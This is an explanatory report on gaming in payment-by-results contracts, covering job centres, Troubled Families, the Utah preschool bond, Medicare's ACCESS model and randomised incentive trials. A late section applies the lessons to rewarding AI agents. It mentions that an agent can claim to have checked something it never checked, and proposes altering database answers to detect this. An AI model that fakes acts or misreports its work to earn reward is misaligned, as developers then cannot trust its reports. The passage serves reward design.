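If Hanoi had paid for a fall in the number of living rats instead of for tails, nobody would have had a reason to breed them. Many governments now pay for outcomes in contracts for services to people. Under payment by results, a contractor earns its fee when a jobseeker is in work or a patient's blood pressure has fallen, however many appointments that took. This removes the reward for needless service, but a contractor can still earn money without helping anyone. It can choose clients who will succeed easily, measure them when they look their best, or collect fees for improvements that would have happened anyway.

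### Creaming and parking

Suppose a job centre earns £4,000 whenever a client finds lasting work, and that proper help costs the centre £1,000 per client. Two clients, with invented figures, look like this:

| Client | Chance of work without help | Chance of work with help | Centre's average profit if it does nothing | Centre's average profit if it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 65% | £2,400 | £1,600 |
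| Ben | 10% | 30% | £400 | £200 |

The centre makes the most money by recruiting people like Anna, which is called creaming, and by keeping people like Ben enrolled without helping them, which is called parking. Help would do four times as much for Ben as for Anna, but helping him costs £1,000 and raises the centre's expected fee by only £800.

A fee above £5,000 would make it worthwhile for the centre to help Ben. But if the government raised the fee to £6,000 for every client, the centre would also collect an average of £3,600 for Anna without helping her. The government could avoid this by paying more for clients like Ben than for clients like Anna, but it would have to tell them apart in advance.

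### When American training centres discharged their trainees

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 funded about 600 local centres that trained poor and unemployed Americans. States paid bonuses to centres that met performance standards for measures such as the share of trainees who had a job when they left and their average wage.

A centre could choose a trainee's official leaving date, up to 90 days after the training ended. The economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke studied the centres' records and found that centres tended to discharge trainees with jobs immediately and keep unemployed trainees enrolled until the 90 days ran out.

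A training centre can raise its employment rate considerably by choosing when to discharge each trainee. Suppose 50 of 100 trainees have a job when training ends, and a tenth of those still unemployed find one each month. If the centre discharges everyone on the last day of training, its employment rate is 50%. If it discharges the 50 with jobs at once and waits three months to discharge the others, about 14 more will have found work, and the rate is 64%. Trainees who were discharged with a job but lose it during those three months still count as successes.

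The bonuses also depended on results for each programme year, which ended in June. A centre that had comfortably met its standard could discharge its remaining unemployed trainees in June without losing its bonus and start the next year without them. Courty and Marschke's *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004) found that centres timed their reports to earn larger bonuses, and concluded that this made the training less effective.

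Researchers drew lots among about 20,000 applicants at 16 centres to decide who could enter the programme, then followed everyone's earnings. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) used this experiment to compare the short-term results that earned bonuses under the standards with the programme's long-term impacts. The two were only weakly related, and in some cases the relationship was negative. A trainee's wage on leaving depends heavily on what she could have earned without training, so a high wage is poor evidence that the training worked.

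The same paper found that creaming did little damage to the programme's overall impact, because applicants with good prospects gained about as much from training as those with poor ones. Creaming was still unfair to the people the centres turned away. Not every centre did it, either. Heckman, Smith and Taber found that staff at the centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, favoured the least employable applicants, even though the bonuses encouraged the opposite.

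### The Work Programme's payment groups

Britain tried to prevent creaming and parking by paying more for people who were expected to be harder to place. The Work Programme, which began in 2011, paid private firms and charities to find jobs for long-term unemployed people. It divided them into nine payment groups, mainly by the benefit they received. A provider could earn about £3,800 in total for a young jobseeker and about £13,700 for someone who had spent years on a sickness benefit. Providers received most of the money only after the person had been in work for three or six months, with further payments if the person stayed in work.

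The groups were too broad. One person on a sickness benefit might be recovering from an operation and ready to return to her old job, while another might have severe depression and no qualifications. A provider earned the same for either, so it could still cream and park within each group. The official evaluation, which the government commissioned from outside researchers, found that advisers gave more attention to the people they considered closest to work and that the higher prices did little to change whom they helped.

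The National Audit Office reported in 2014 that providers planned to spend less than half as much on each of the hardest-to-help participants as they had planned when they bid for the contracts, and that results for these groups were below expectations. For participants overall, the programme was by then doing about as well as earlier schemes at a slightly lower cost, but ministers had hoped for a larger improvement.

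Providers could also earn money for jobs that people would have found anyway. The government estimated how many would find work without the programme and used this to set minimum standards, but it paid for every qualifying job. In the first 14 months, providers earned a job payment for only 3.6% of participants, against an expected 11.9%. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee pointed out that this was below the government's estimate for people who received no help. The economy was weak, so the estimate may have been too high, but nobody could tell from the payments whether it was.

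A badly chosen denominator made the later results look better than they were. Under the contracts, performance was the number of jobs in a year divided by the number of new participants that year. Many of the jobs went to people who had joined earlier, so the ratio rose when fewer people joined. The National Audit Office reported that the government expected to pay £31 million in performance bonuses for 2014–15, when an accurate measure would have justified about £6 million.

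### Troubled Families

In 2012 the British government began paying English councils to "turn around" 120,000 families with problems such as crime, truancy and unemployment. A council received up to £4,000 per family, partly in advance and partly for results. It could claim the results payment if an adult moved from benefits into steady work. Alternatively, it could claim if the children were attending school regularly, the family's antisocial behaviour had fallen by 60% over six months, and offending by its children had fallen by a third.

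By May 2015 councils had reported success with 116,654 of roughly 118,000 families, or 99%. Very few social programmes succeed with nearly everyone, so this figure should have raised suspicion. Some councils had searched their records for families that already met the targets, then claimed payment for them.

The official evaluation, published in October 2016, used administrative records from 56 councils to compare families in the programme with similar families outside it. The evaluators were "unable to find consistent evidence" of any significant impact on employment, benefits, school attendance or child welfare.

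Both results can be correct. Families entered the programme when several things were going wrong at once, and many crises pass without help. If a teenager commits nine offences in six unusually bad months and six offences over the next half-year, the family has met the offending target, whether or not anyone from the programme visited. The comparison families improved as well, so the evaluation found no clear impact even though the councils found almost total success.

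The evaluation doesn't prove that the help was useless, because the records were patchy, some families had been in the programme for only a short time, and comparison families could receive other council services. A 2019 evaluation of the redesigned programme, with better data, found that 1.7% of its children were in care about two years after joining, compared with 2.5% of similar children outside it. These figures are more believable than 99%, and the government got them by using a comparison group rather than the councils' claims for payment.

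### The Utah preschool bond

A social impact bond is a form of payment by results in which private investors fund a service and a government repays them if the service works. In 2013 Goldman Sachs and the investor J.B. Pritzker agreed to lend up to $7 million for preschool places in Utah. The repayments depended on how many children later avoided special education, because special education is expensive for the state.

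The programme decided how many children would have needed special education by giving them a picture vocabulary test when they entered preschool. In the first group of 595 children, 110 of the four-year-olds scored low enough to count as likely to need it. Only one of the 110 used special education in kindergarten. The investors received about $267,000 for the savings on the other 109.

This calculation assumes that all 110 would have needed special education without preschool. Early-education researchers interviewed by the New York Times in November 2015 considered that implausible. Good preschools usually reduce special education by far less than 99%. The test was also in English, and many of the children spoke another language at home, so some of the low scores reflected unfamiliarity with English rather than a learning difficulty.

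There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 110 children would have used special education without preschool. If 20% would have, the programme prevented 21 cases (22 − 1), but the state paid for 109. The children may have benefited in other ways, but the contract didn't pay for those benefits.

### How Medicare's ACCESS model pays

Medicare began a much larger test of payment for outcomes on 5 July 2026. Its ten-year ACCESS model pays organisations that use technology, such as apps and connected blood pressure cuffs, to manage chronic conditions. In *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments* (2025), Abe Sutton and Jacob Shiff, who help run the programme at CMS, argue that paying for activities can limit innovation and increase costs, while paying for outcomes lets clinicians use whatever works.

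The argument is especially strong for software, because an app can send a million check-in messages for almost nothing, while a doctor has time for only so many appointments. A fee for each message could therefore be ruinous for the payer. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* gives this as a reason for not simply extending Medicare's usual fees.

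CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* gives the rules until the end of 2027. For a patient with high blood pressure and no serious heart, kidney or diabetic disease, the first year's payment is $360, of which Medicare pays $288. Medicare pays half of its share monthly and withholds the other half until the year ends. The organisation then earns the full amount if at least 50% of its patients met all their targets.

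If fewer than 50% succeed, Medicare multiplies the full payment by the success rate divided by 50%, but never cuts it by more than half. For an organisation with 100 such patients, this gives:

| Patients who meet every target | Medicare's total payment |
|---|---|
| 10 | $14,400 |
| 25 | $14,400 |
| 40 | $23,040 |
| 50 | $28,800 |
| 80 | $28,800 |

Each additional success between 25 and 50 earns an organisation $576, twice what Medicare pays for a patient's whole year. Additional successes outside that range earn nothing. An organisation that expects 50 successes can therefore neglect the other half of its patients without losing any of this money, much as an ambulance service gained little by exceeding 75%. CMS plans to publish each organisation's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were, which gives organisations some reason to aim for more than 50.

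The 50% threshold is also sensible, because organisations would have been far more cautious about whom they enrolled if CMS had required 90%. Patients who stop responding still count in the denominator, so an organisation can't improve its rate by losing touch with the patients it failed to help.

### Targets that depend on the starting point

A patient can meet most of the targets in either of two ways, which CMS calls control and minimum improvement. For blood pressure, control means a final systolic reading (the higher of the two numbers) below 130 mm Hg, and minimum improvement means a fall of at least 15 mm Hg. CMS's *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar* (2026) gives three examples. A patient who starts at 152 must reach 137, one who starts at 140 must get below 130, and one who starts at 126 must stay below 130.

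Giving each patient a personal target protects against creaming better than the Work Programme's nine groups did. With a single target of 130, organisations would avoid anybody who started at 170. But they can still choose where to advertise, and patients who sign up for a health app are probably more motivated than others. An organisation may also propose additional medical exclusions for CMS to approve, though it can't exclude a whole condition.

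Patients who are already healthy can be profitable too. Medicare halves the payment for someone who starts with every measure at its target, but under the Request for Applications an organisation gets the full first-year payment if another clinician referred the patient. Keeping a well-medicated patient at 126 is useful but much easier than bringing someone down from 160.

### Regression to the mean

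Measuring improvement from each patient's starting point has a different problem, regression to the mean. Someone with an unusually high blood pressure reading today will probably have a lower one next time, even without treatment. Blood pressure changes constantly, and the American Medical Association (AMA, 2019) warns doctors that one measurement is only a snapshot, which 27 factors can affect.

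Suppose patients' true pressures average 140 with a standard deviation of 10, and that a single reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 as well. A patient reads 160. Her true pressure could be 170 with a reading 10 too low, or 150 with a reading 10 too high. The second is much more likely, because far more people have a true pressure of 150 than of 170. The best estimate is:

true pressure = average + (10² / (10² + 10²)) × (reading − average)

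= 140 + ½ × 20 = 150

Her next reading will therefore be about 150 on average, a 10-point improvement without any care. The Request for Applications used a 10-point fall as its example of a target, and half of patients like her would meet it by chance.

CMS has since raised the target to 15 points. It also requires each submitted result to be the average of at least three readings from an approved cuff that transmits them automatically, so nobody can enter a favorable number by hand. If the errors in the three readings are independent, averaging reduces the error's standard deviation from 10 to about 5.8. But three readings taken within ten minutes will all be too high if the patient has just had an argument. The last column below assumes that half of the error variance comes from conditions that day, which affect all three readings equally.

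| First result | Result needed | Chance of success without care, one reading | Three readings, independent errors | Three readings, half the error shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | Below 130 | 21% | 10% | 17% |
| 150 | 135 | 21% | 5% | 14% |
| 160 | 145 | 34% | 10% | 25% |
| 170 | 155 | 50% | 16% | 39% |

These changes help a great deal, but how much depends on whether the readings are taken on different days. The rules refer organisations to clinical guidelines on measuring blood pressure but don't themselves require separate days. Patients with the highest first readings are still the most likely to count as successes by chance, so organisations still have an incentive to recruit people straight after an alarming reading.

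The percentages cover only blood pressure, and a patient must meet every target that applies. Someone with obesity also has to lose 5% of her weight or bring her body mass index below 30, which rarely happens by chance. A patient who has only high blood pressure and isn't obese also has to avoid gaining more than 5% in weight and submit some baseline tests, so blood pressure will usually decide the result.

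CMS has a separate rule for people whose pressure rises only in front of a doctor, known as white-coat hypertension. If home readings show that a new patient doesn't have high blood pressure, and she takes no medication for it and has no other qualifying condition, she leaves the programme. An organisation that reports this keeps up to two months of payments, while one that hides it must repay everything. This is a good rule because it gives organisations a financial reason to be honest. But it covers only people with no hypertension, so someone with a true pressure of 150 who happened to read 160 remains enrolled.

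A simple way to remove most of the effect would be to choose patients using one measurement and take another on a later day as the baseline. Patients chosen for a reading of 160 would then average 150 both at baseline and at the end. Some patients' baselines already avoid the effect, because a doctor diagnosed them years ago and they weren't enrolled for a high reading that week.

### Choosing the date in ACCESS

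The American training centres could choose a discharge date within 90 days. ACCESS organisations have longer. They can submit a blood pressure baseline at any time in the first 60 days, and a final result at any time from 90 days before the end of the year to 60 days after it, as long as the measurement is no more than 15 days old. An early success still counts if the patient's pressure later rises again. The organisation must keep reporting results, but CMS uses these later results only for monitoring.

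Suppose a patient's baseline is 160 and her true pressure stays at 155 all year. The average of three independent readings has about a 4% chance of being 145 or lower. If the organisation measures her on ten occasions during the final window and submits the first result that passes, the chance rises to 35%. Software would have the same effect, even if no one intended it, if it asked patients to measure again after a disappointing result and submitted the first good one.

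For pain, depression and anxiety, organisations can submit a final result up to 180 days early. These conditions often come and go, and people tend to seek help when they feel worst. A patient with depression can enter the programme with a score of 10 or more on a standard questionnaire and counts as a success if the score falls by 5 points. An organisation can therefore wait for a fortnight in the second half of the year when the patient feels better, and it has a reasonable chance of finding one.

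CMS has a reason to allow early results, since patients who have recovered may stop answering questionnaires. It can also audit the cuffs' records to see how many measurements an organisation took before submitting one. A stricter rule would average all the results from the last three months. Extra measurements would then make the final figure more accurate instead of giving the organisation more chances to pass.

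### The control group

Unlike the Work Programme and the Utah bond, ACCESS has a randomised control group. CMS assigns 10% of applicants to this group, and they stay on ordinary Medicare care for 12 months before they can enrol. Because only chance separates them from the patients who enrol, the comparison accounts for regression to the mean, motivation and everything else that would have happened anyway. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the government may make the model permanent if it improves care without raising costs, or cuts costs without harming care.

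The payments don't depend on this comparison. Suppose 45% of enrolled patients meet their targets and 30% of the control group do too. The impact is 15 percentage points, but the organisation receives 90% of its full payment (45/50). If 45% of the control group also met their targets, the impact would be zero and the organisation would receive the same amount.

Paying each organisation for its own impact would be difficult with so few controls. An organisation with 500 applicants would have about 50 in its control group, and its estimated impact could easily be wrong by 15 percentage points in either direction. CMS could pool the controls nationally to get a precise baseline, but organisations that recruited patients likely to recover would then beat that baseline without helping anyone.

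CMS would also find it hard to compare blood pressure with a control group, because it assigns people to that group when an organisation checks their eligibility, before anyone submits a baseline reading. CMS will have the control group's Medicare claims and plans to run surveys, so it can compare hospital stays and spending. To compare blood pressure, it would have to collect readings from people it has just turned away.

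The first full years of care end in July 2027, so it is too early to know whether ACCESS improves anyone's health, but CMS is expanding it anyway. Vaidya (2026), in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*, reports that the additions include chronic lung disease, substance use disorder and help with quitting tobacco. According to Landi (2026), in *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*, officials also hope to align other insurers' payments with it.

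### Is gaming inevitable?

Lowe and Wilson (2017) argue in *Playing the Game of Outcomes-based Performance Management* that better rules can't solve the problem, because payment for outcomes depends on two false assumptions. The first is that a payer can measure outcomes cheaply enough to manage by them. As a counterexample, they cite an American experiment with a guaranteed minimum income, which cost $3 million to run and another $5 million to evaluate. Payers who can't afford such research use a simple proxy and call it an outcome.

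The second assumption is that a particular service produces the outcome. Outcomes such as obesity have many other causes, and the same help can affect two people differently. Staff know they don't control the result, so they concentrate on the data, which they do control. Reclassifying a client costs less than improving the service and is certain to change the figures, which a better service may not do.

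In an interview for a study of American welfare offices by Soss, Fording and Schram, an official described a client who drove her pastor to church on Sundays. Staff asked the pastor to sign a form calling this community service, and the drives counted towards the hours the programme required. The study also found that staff usually thought it was easier to change which clients they took than to serve their existing clients better.

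Defenders of targets rely mainly on statistics. George Boyne and Alex Chen found that English councils with a target for exam results did better than other councils and better than they had before. They found no sign that schools had kept weak pupils out of the exams, though they acknowledged that schools may have concentrated on pupils just below the pass mark. Boyne later reviewed the research on performance management and concluded that, on balance, it is associated with better services. Kelman and Friedman also found no evidence of the expected distortions when they studied waiting times in English hospitals.

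Lowe and Wilson accept that the figures improved. They explain this by arguing that staff who game a measure also produce the data that researchers later analyse, so the gaming may leave no trace. This is a fair warning about school or council records, but it can also become an excuse to dismiss any favourable result. It doesn't apply to records that staff can't shape. Gruber and colleagues, for example, found fewer deaths under the four-hour target, and a hospital can't easily reclassify a death. Trials that randomly assign providers to different payment schemes can provide even stronger evidence.

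Their claim about causes is also too strong. Nobody can tell whether a particular jobseeker would have found work without help, but a randomised comparison can show how many out of a thousand would have. It may be expensive for a programme with 300 families but cheap for one with 300,000, especially if the government already holds the records.

"Inevitable" is too strong a word for what their own account supports. They expect less gaming where competition is weaker and less depends on the figures, and they accept that many staff want to help people, as the staff in Corpus Christi did. The Centre for Public Impact, a non-profit that advises governments, goes further than they do, saying that outcome-based contracting "doesn't produce good outcomes in real life". It cites the National Audit Office's advice that payment by results suits services whose results a payer can measure and attribute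 to the provider, and adds that this is almost never possible.

One British contract came close to meeting that condition. From 2010, a social impact bond paid for charities to support men leaving Peterborough prison after short sentences. The payment depended on reconvictions among all these men, including those who refused help, so the charities gained nothing by choosing easy clients. The measure counted every reconviction within a fixed period of 12 months after release, which gave the charities a reason to keep helping men who had already reoffended. Independent researchers compared the men with similar prisoners released elsewhere, whom they found in national police records.

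Across the two groups that the bond covered, reconvictions were 9% lower than in the comparison group. This was above the 7.5% needed for payment, so the investors got their money back with a return of about 3% a year. The matching could only use what was in the records, so the Peterborough men may have differed in unrecorded ways, such as whether they had a home to go to. But if the comparison group had improved as much as they did, the investors would have received nothing.

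## Trials that compare paying for acts with paying for results

The Peterborough bond paid for results, but nobody paid a similar group of charities for the number of prisoners they met, so the bond's success is not evidence about which kind of payment works better. To compare the two, researchers have to randomly assign similar providers to each kind of payment, as a team in the Indian state of Karnataka did with maternity care.

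### Two contracts for maternity care

In *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2021) offered some providers money for following guidelines and others money for their patients' health. They call the recommended steps of care "inputs" and the patients' health "outputs", but under the OECD's definitions these are outputs and outcomes. To avoid confusion, this report uses the terms "guideline contract" and "health contract".

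The trial covered 135 private providers in rural areas, according to *Designing Contracts for Healthcare Providers in India*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that tests anti-poverty programmes. The researchers gave 38 providers the guideline contract and 53 the health contract, and the other 44 got no incentive. The guideline contract paid for care above a baseline level at every stage from pregnancy to the newborn's first weeks. The health contract paid for fewer cases of haemorrhage after birth, pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy) and sepsis, with a bonus if no newborn died. A provider could earn up to about $2,700 under either contract. All 135 providers received the same official guidelines on good maternity care.

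About a year later, the researchers interviewed 2,895 mothers:

| | Guideline contract | Health contract |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in haemorrhage, against no incentive | 8.4 percentage points (23%) | 7.4 percentage points (20%) |
| Effect on sepsis, pre-eclampsia and newborn deaths | None found | None found |
| Average payment per provider | $252 | $1,033 |

The health contract cost four times as much for about the same benefit. The benefits were probably similar partly because providers in both groups gave more of the medicines that reduce bleeding. Providers on the health contract could try anything, but they mostly did what the guidelines already recommended.

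The newborn bonus probably explains some of the extra cost. Karnataka's newborn death rate was about 25 per 1,000, so a provider with 21 births (the average number of mothers interviewed per provider) had a 59% chance of having no deaths even if it changed nothing (0.975²¹ ≈ 0.59). The contract had no detectable effect on newborn deaths, so most of these bonuses must have gone to providers who would have had no deaths anyway.

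Paying for results can be expensive even without such a bonus. Suppose an act costs the provider c per patient and raises the chance of a good result from s to s + d. A payer who can see the act needs to pay only c for it. A payer who rewards good results must offer at least c/d for each one, or the act isn't worth the provider's trouble. The average payment per patient is then:

(s + d) × c/d = c(1 + s/d)

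If an act costs the provider c and raises the share of mothers who avoid a haemorrhage from 63% to 71%, a payer who rewards only the result must pay an average of about 8.9c per mother to make the act worthwhile for the provider. Paying only for improvement on a baseline removes most of the excess over c, as long as the payer sets the baseline accurately. The fourfold difference in payments in Karnataka also depended on the rates the researchers chose, and nobody knows whether a cheaper contract for health outcomes would have worked as well.

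The evidence that the two contracts were equally effective is not very firm. 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, had earlier reported that the guideline contract cut haemorrhage by 28% but the health contract did not reduce it. The later analysis is more favourable to paying for health, but such a large change in the estimate gives payers reason to be cautious. The percentages also imply that more than a third of mothers without an incentivised provider had a haemorrhage, far more than hospitals usually record. The mothers probably reported some heavy bleeding that a doctor wouldn't have counted as haemorrhage.

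Training seemed to matter only under the health contract. Providers with different qualifications did equally well under the guideline contract, but J-PAL reports that under the health contract haemorrhage fell by 11 points more for providers with advanced obstetric training than for the rest. The published abstract says only that they "may have performed better", and a sample of 53 providers can't support much more than that. The same caution applies to J-PAL's finding that the health contract worked only for the less conscientious providers.

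### Photographs of teachers in Rajasthan

Paying teachers to turn up for work improved children's learning in Rajasthan, even though attendance is a much cruder act to reward than following a medical guideline. The charity Seva Mandir runs small one-teacher village schools there, which close whenever the teacher is absent. In August 2003, teachers were absent 44% of the time.

Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011), in *Incentives Work*, studied a trial in which the charity gave cameras to teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The day counted only if the photographs were at least five hours apart and each included at least eight children. The cameras stamped the date and time, and a seal on the buttons would have revealed tampering. These teachers earned 500 rupees a month, plus 50 for each day they worked beyond the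 tenth. Teachers in 56 comparison schools received a flat 1,000 rupees a month.

Over 30 months of unannounced visits, the teachers with cameras were absent 21% of the time, compared with 42% for the others. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. They were also more likely to move up to a government school (26% did, compared with 16% in the other schools).

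The visitors found teachers in open camera schools just as likely to be talking to the class or to have used the blackboard as teachers in open comparison schools, even though a teacher could have collected the bonus by sitting in the classroom and doing nothing. Lessons needed little preparation (one teacher said he chose the day's activities on the walk to school), so teaching took little extra effort once a teacher was there, which made attendance and teaching complements in multitask theory.

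There was a little cheating. The researchers had photographs and an unannounced visit for 1,337 school days. On 54 of these days (4%), the teacher appeared in both photographs but was missing when the visitor came.

The teachers seem to have responded to the bonus, not just to being watched by the cameras. A teacher who had missed most of the month could no longer earn a bonus, although the camera was still recording. These teachers became much more likely to come in when a new month began and they could earn the bonus again. Teachers who had already worked more than ten days that month showed no such jump. Rajasthan's government then tried a similar system on its nurses, with time stamps and heavy pay cuts for absence. Absence fell by about half at first, but after officials began to grant exemptions, the nurses were soon absent as often as before, even though the time stamps continued.

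### Exam prizes in Kenya

A Dutch charity in western Kenya rewarded teachers for exam results. Each year it gave prizes, such as a suit or a tea set, to every upper-grade teacher in schools whose pupils scored well or improved on the district exams. The prizes were worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) compared 50 randomly chosen schools that could win prizes with 50 that could not.

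By the second year, the schools competing for prizes were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the prize formula. About two-thirds of this lead came from more pupils sitting the exam. The formula gave pupils who missed the exam 15 out of 100 in most subjects and 0 in English, while those who took it averaged 38. Persuading one more pupil to sit it therefore added about 25 points to the school's total, as much as raising 25 pupils' scores by a point each. The charity had set these low scores to stop teachers pushing weak pupils out, and dropout rates didn't rise.

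Scores on the district exams also rose, by about 0.14 standard deviations. On a separate exam with no prizes attached, the difference was close to zero. Teachers were still absent about a fifth of the time and set no more homework, but they held more cramming sessions. The extra practice seems to have helped pupils especially with multiple-choice questions, where guessing is better than leaving an answer blank.

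The advantage in scores under the prize formula almost disappeared the year after the prizes stopped. A 2003 version of the paper attributed this to teachers manipulating short-run scores and stated that pupils did not retain their gains. The 2010 version is less definite, because the exam scores themselves were still slightly higher and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a lasting gain or no gain.

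Rajasthan's attendance bonus did more for learning than Kenya's exam prizes, but the programmes differed in more than whether they paid for acts or results. The Rajasthan teachers had short contracts and each earned a bonus for their own attendance, while the Kenyan teachers had secure government jobs and shared a prize based on the whole school's performance. Glewwe and colleagues cite a randomised trial in India by Muralidharan and Sundararaman, in which paying for test scores raised marks on unfamiliar questions and in subjects that carried no reward. As in Kenya, it did not improve teachers' attendance.

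### Blood tests and children's weight

A cramming session can raise an exam mark, but it can't raise the amount of haemoglobin in a child's blood. Miller, Luo and colleagues (2012), in *Effectiveness of provider incentives for anaemia reduction in rural China*, measured haemoglobin in pupils aged 9 to 11 at 72 primary schools. The staff who took the measurements didn't know which schools were receiving what. These are the gains relative to schools that received nothing:

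| What the school head received | Gain in haemoglobin (g/L) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information about anaemia | 1.5 | −1.1 to 4.1 |
| Information and a subsidy without conditions | 0.8 | −1.8 to 3.3 |
| Information, a subsidy and payment for reducing anaemia | 2.4 | 0 to 4.9 |

Anaemia fell by 24% in the schools whose heads could earn the payment, which Miller and colleagues call modestly effective. That may overstate the effect of the payment itself, which added only 1.6 g/L of haemoglobin to what the information and subsidy achieved. With 15 schools in each of these groups, chance could easily produce such a difference. The information and the payment both worked much better where heads already had incentives for good exam results. Those heads may only have needed to learn that anaemic children do worse in class, though the researchers hadn't assigned the exam incentives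 at random.

The size of a payment can matter too. *Performance-based incentives and community health workers’ outputs, a systematic review* (2021) describes three studies of childcare workers in Indian slums who earned a bonus for each malnourished child whose weight improved. In one, a bonus of 100 rupees per child, combined with a free recipe book for mothers, reduced malnutrition from 43.0% to 38.8% in three months. The bonus and the book each had a negligible effect alone. A follow-up found no significant effect from 100 rupees and a 5.3% reduction from 200. None of these results extends beyond three months, so they don't show whether the children stayed better fed.

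### Payments without conditions

Health programmes in poorer countries usually pay for acts. Under performance-based financing, a clinic earns money for services such as prenatal visits, often adjusted for quality. In *Improving Effective Coverage in Health* (2022), Damien de Walque, Eeshani Kandpal and colleagues at the World Bank reviewed trials of these schemes. They found that the payments can produce substantial gains compared with business as usual, at least in low-income countries with centralised health systems. It was much less clear that the payments worked better than giving clinics a budget and letting them decide how to spend it.

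A performance scheme gives clinics both more money and a reason to do more. Comparing these clinics with ones that get neither can't separate the two effects, so trials without a third group that receives unconditional funds will tend to overstate the incentive's effect. The World Bank's *Focus on quality key to effective healthcare reform in developing nations* (2022) reports that the schemes increased the number of patients treated but often failed to improve the quality of their care.

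The reviewers explain this well in an LSE interview, *Improving effective health coverage* (2022). They attribute about two-thirds of the causes of poor primary care to things other than workers' lack of effort. Paying a nurse more won't help her make a correct diagnosis if she has no working blood pressure cuff. India's payments for births in health facilities had much the same problem.

### When an act is the better target

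Paying for an act makes sense when the payer already knows that the act produces the result. Medicines that reduce bleeding after birth are a good example, because doctors had good evidence for them before the Karnataka trial began. The effect doesn't have to be large. An act that prevents eight haemorrhages in every hundred births can be well worth buying if the payer is confident of that figure. J-PAL's summary gives newborns' weight as a contrasting example, since the best care may differ from one mother to another and no fixed list of steps would suit them all.

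The act also has to be harder to fake than to do, which depends on how much of it a cheat must perform to produce the record. Seva Mandir's teachers could have cheated by appearing in two photographs five hours apart with eight children each time, but by then they would have done most of the day's work. Postal workers could record a delivery with one scan, without making the trip.

The choice between the two kinds of payment also depends on the provider's skill. Payment for acts helps most when providers can carry out the right step but wouldn't have chosen it themselves, which may be why less qualified providers in Karnataka did as well as specialists on the guideline contract. Providers who can't carry out the step need training or equipment, and neither kind of payment will help them much. Specialists who can find better methods than those in the guidelines have more to gain from payment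 for results.

### Which conditions hold for an AI agent

Developers know which steps are useful for some of an AI agent's tasks. A booking assistant should check the database before telling a customer that a flight is confirmed, and a coding agent should run the tests before submitting its code. But developers cannot list the steps for solving a problem that nobody has solved. Rewarding only familiar steps would also discourage a capable agent from finding a better method.

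Training can break even a well-known link between a step and a result. Attendance improved learning in Rajasthan because teachers who came to school also taught, although nobody paid them for teaching. An agent rewarded for querying the database has no comparable reason to use the answer, unless its earlier training gave it one.

Many of an agent's acts are also very easy to fake. It can write "I have double-checked the dates" without checking anything. The nearest equivalent to the sealed camera is a log that the database keeps and the agent can't edit. A developer can confirm from the log that the query took place, but not that the agent paid attention to the answer. The developer can test that by sometimes changing the database's answer, for example from "confirmed" to "failed", and checking whether the agent's reply changes too.

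Lack of skill is the weakest reason to prescribe acts to a capable agent, since it often knows the standard procedure already. The results from Karnataka's specialists weakly support this. Paying for results cost $781 more per provider in the health trial, but that argument for prescribing acts doesn't carry over, because reward points are free to the developer.

The remaining advantage of rewarding acts is faster learning. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, an act raises the chance of a good result from 63% to 71%. An experimenter would need about 550 cases with the act and 550 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An agent that learns only from results faces similar noise and has to separate the effects of many acts at once. A reward for the act itself doesn't depend on luck, so the agent can learn to perform the act from far fewer cases.

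AI developers could run their own version of the Karnataka trial quite cheaply. They could train copies of one model from the same starting point, reward some for recommended steps and others for results, and compare them on a measure that neither reward used. They would need several copies for each reward, because copies trained with the same reward can also turn out differently.

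## Writing a reward for results that come late or would have come anyway

Suppose a health charity has thousands of clients, a few nurses and an AI agent that chooses whom the nurses phone. The charity could reward the agent for each completed call, but it wants healthier clients. To reward better health, it has to specify the outcome, find a way to measure it, deal with the months or years before it appears, subtract what would have happened without the call, and penalize the nuisance that calls cause. Researchers have worked on each of these steps in real systems, with mixed success.

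### An algorithm that predicted spending

American health systems use software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one such product, which affected millions of patients. Its designers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Sicker people usually cost more, but Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally ill White patients. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores than White patients who were just as ill.

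At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A more accurate algorithm wouldn't have helped, because it would only have better predicted the lower spending on Black patients.

The researchers then trained new versions and changed only the label, the quantity that a model learns to predict. Black patients made up 14% of those with the top 3% of scores when the label was total cost, and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined health and cost. With that label, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score was 84% smaller.

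A count of chronic conditions includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, so people who rarely see a doctor may look healthier than they are. Even from a perfect measure of illness, a hospital couldn't tell how much its extra help would benefit each patient.

### Finding something to measure

The charity can't examine every client each week, so it needs a measure that is collected automatically. Two health programmes use measures of this kind. ARMMAN, an Indian charity, sends recorded health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers, and its phone logs show how long each woman listens. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe the system that ARMMAN built with Google researchers to choose which mothers get a live call from a health worker. Oralytics, a tooth-brushing app, uses reinforcement learning to decide when to send encouraging messages.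 *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) reports that the app's data come from sensors in the toothbrush.

| System | Outcome wanted | What it predicts or rewards | What this misses |
|---|---|---|---|
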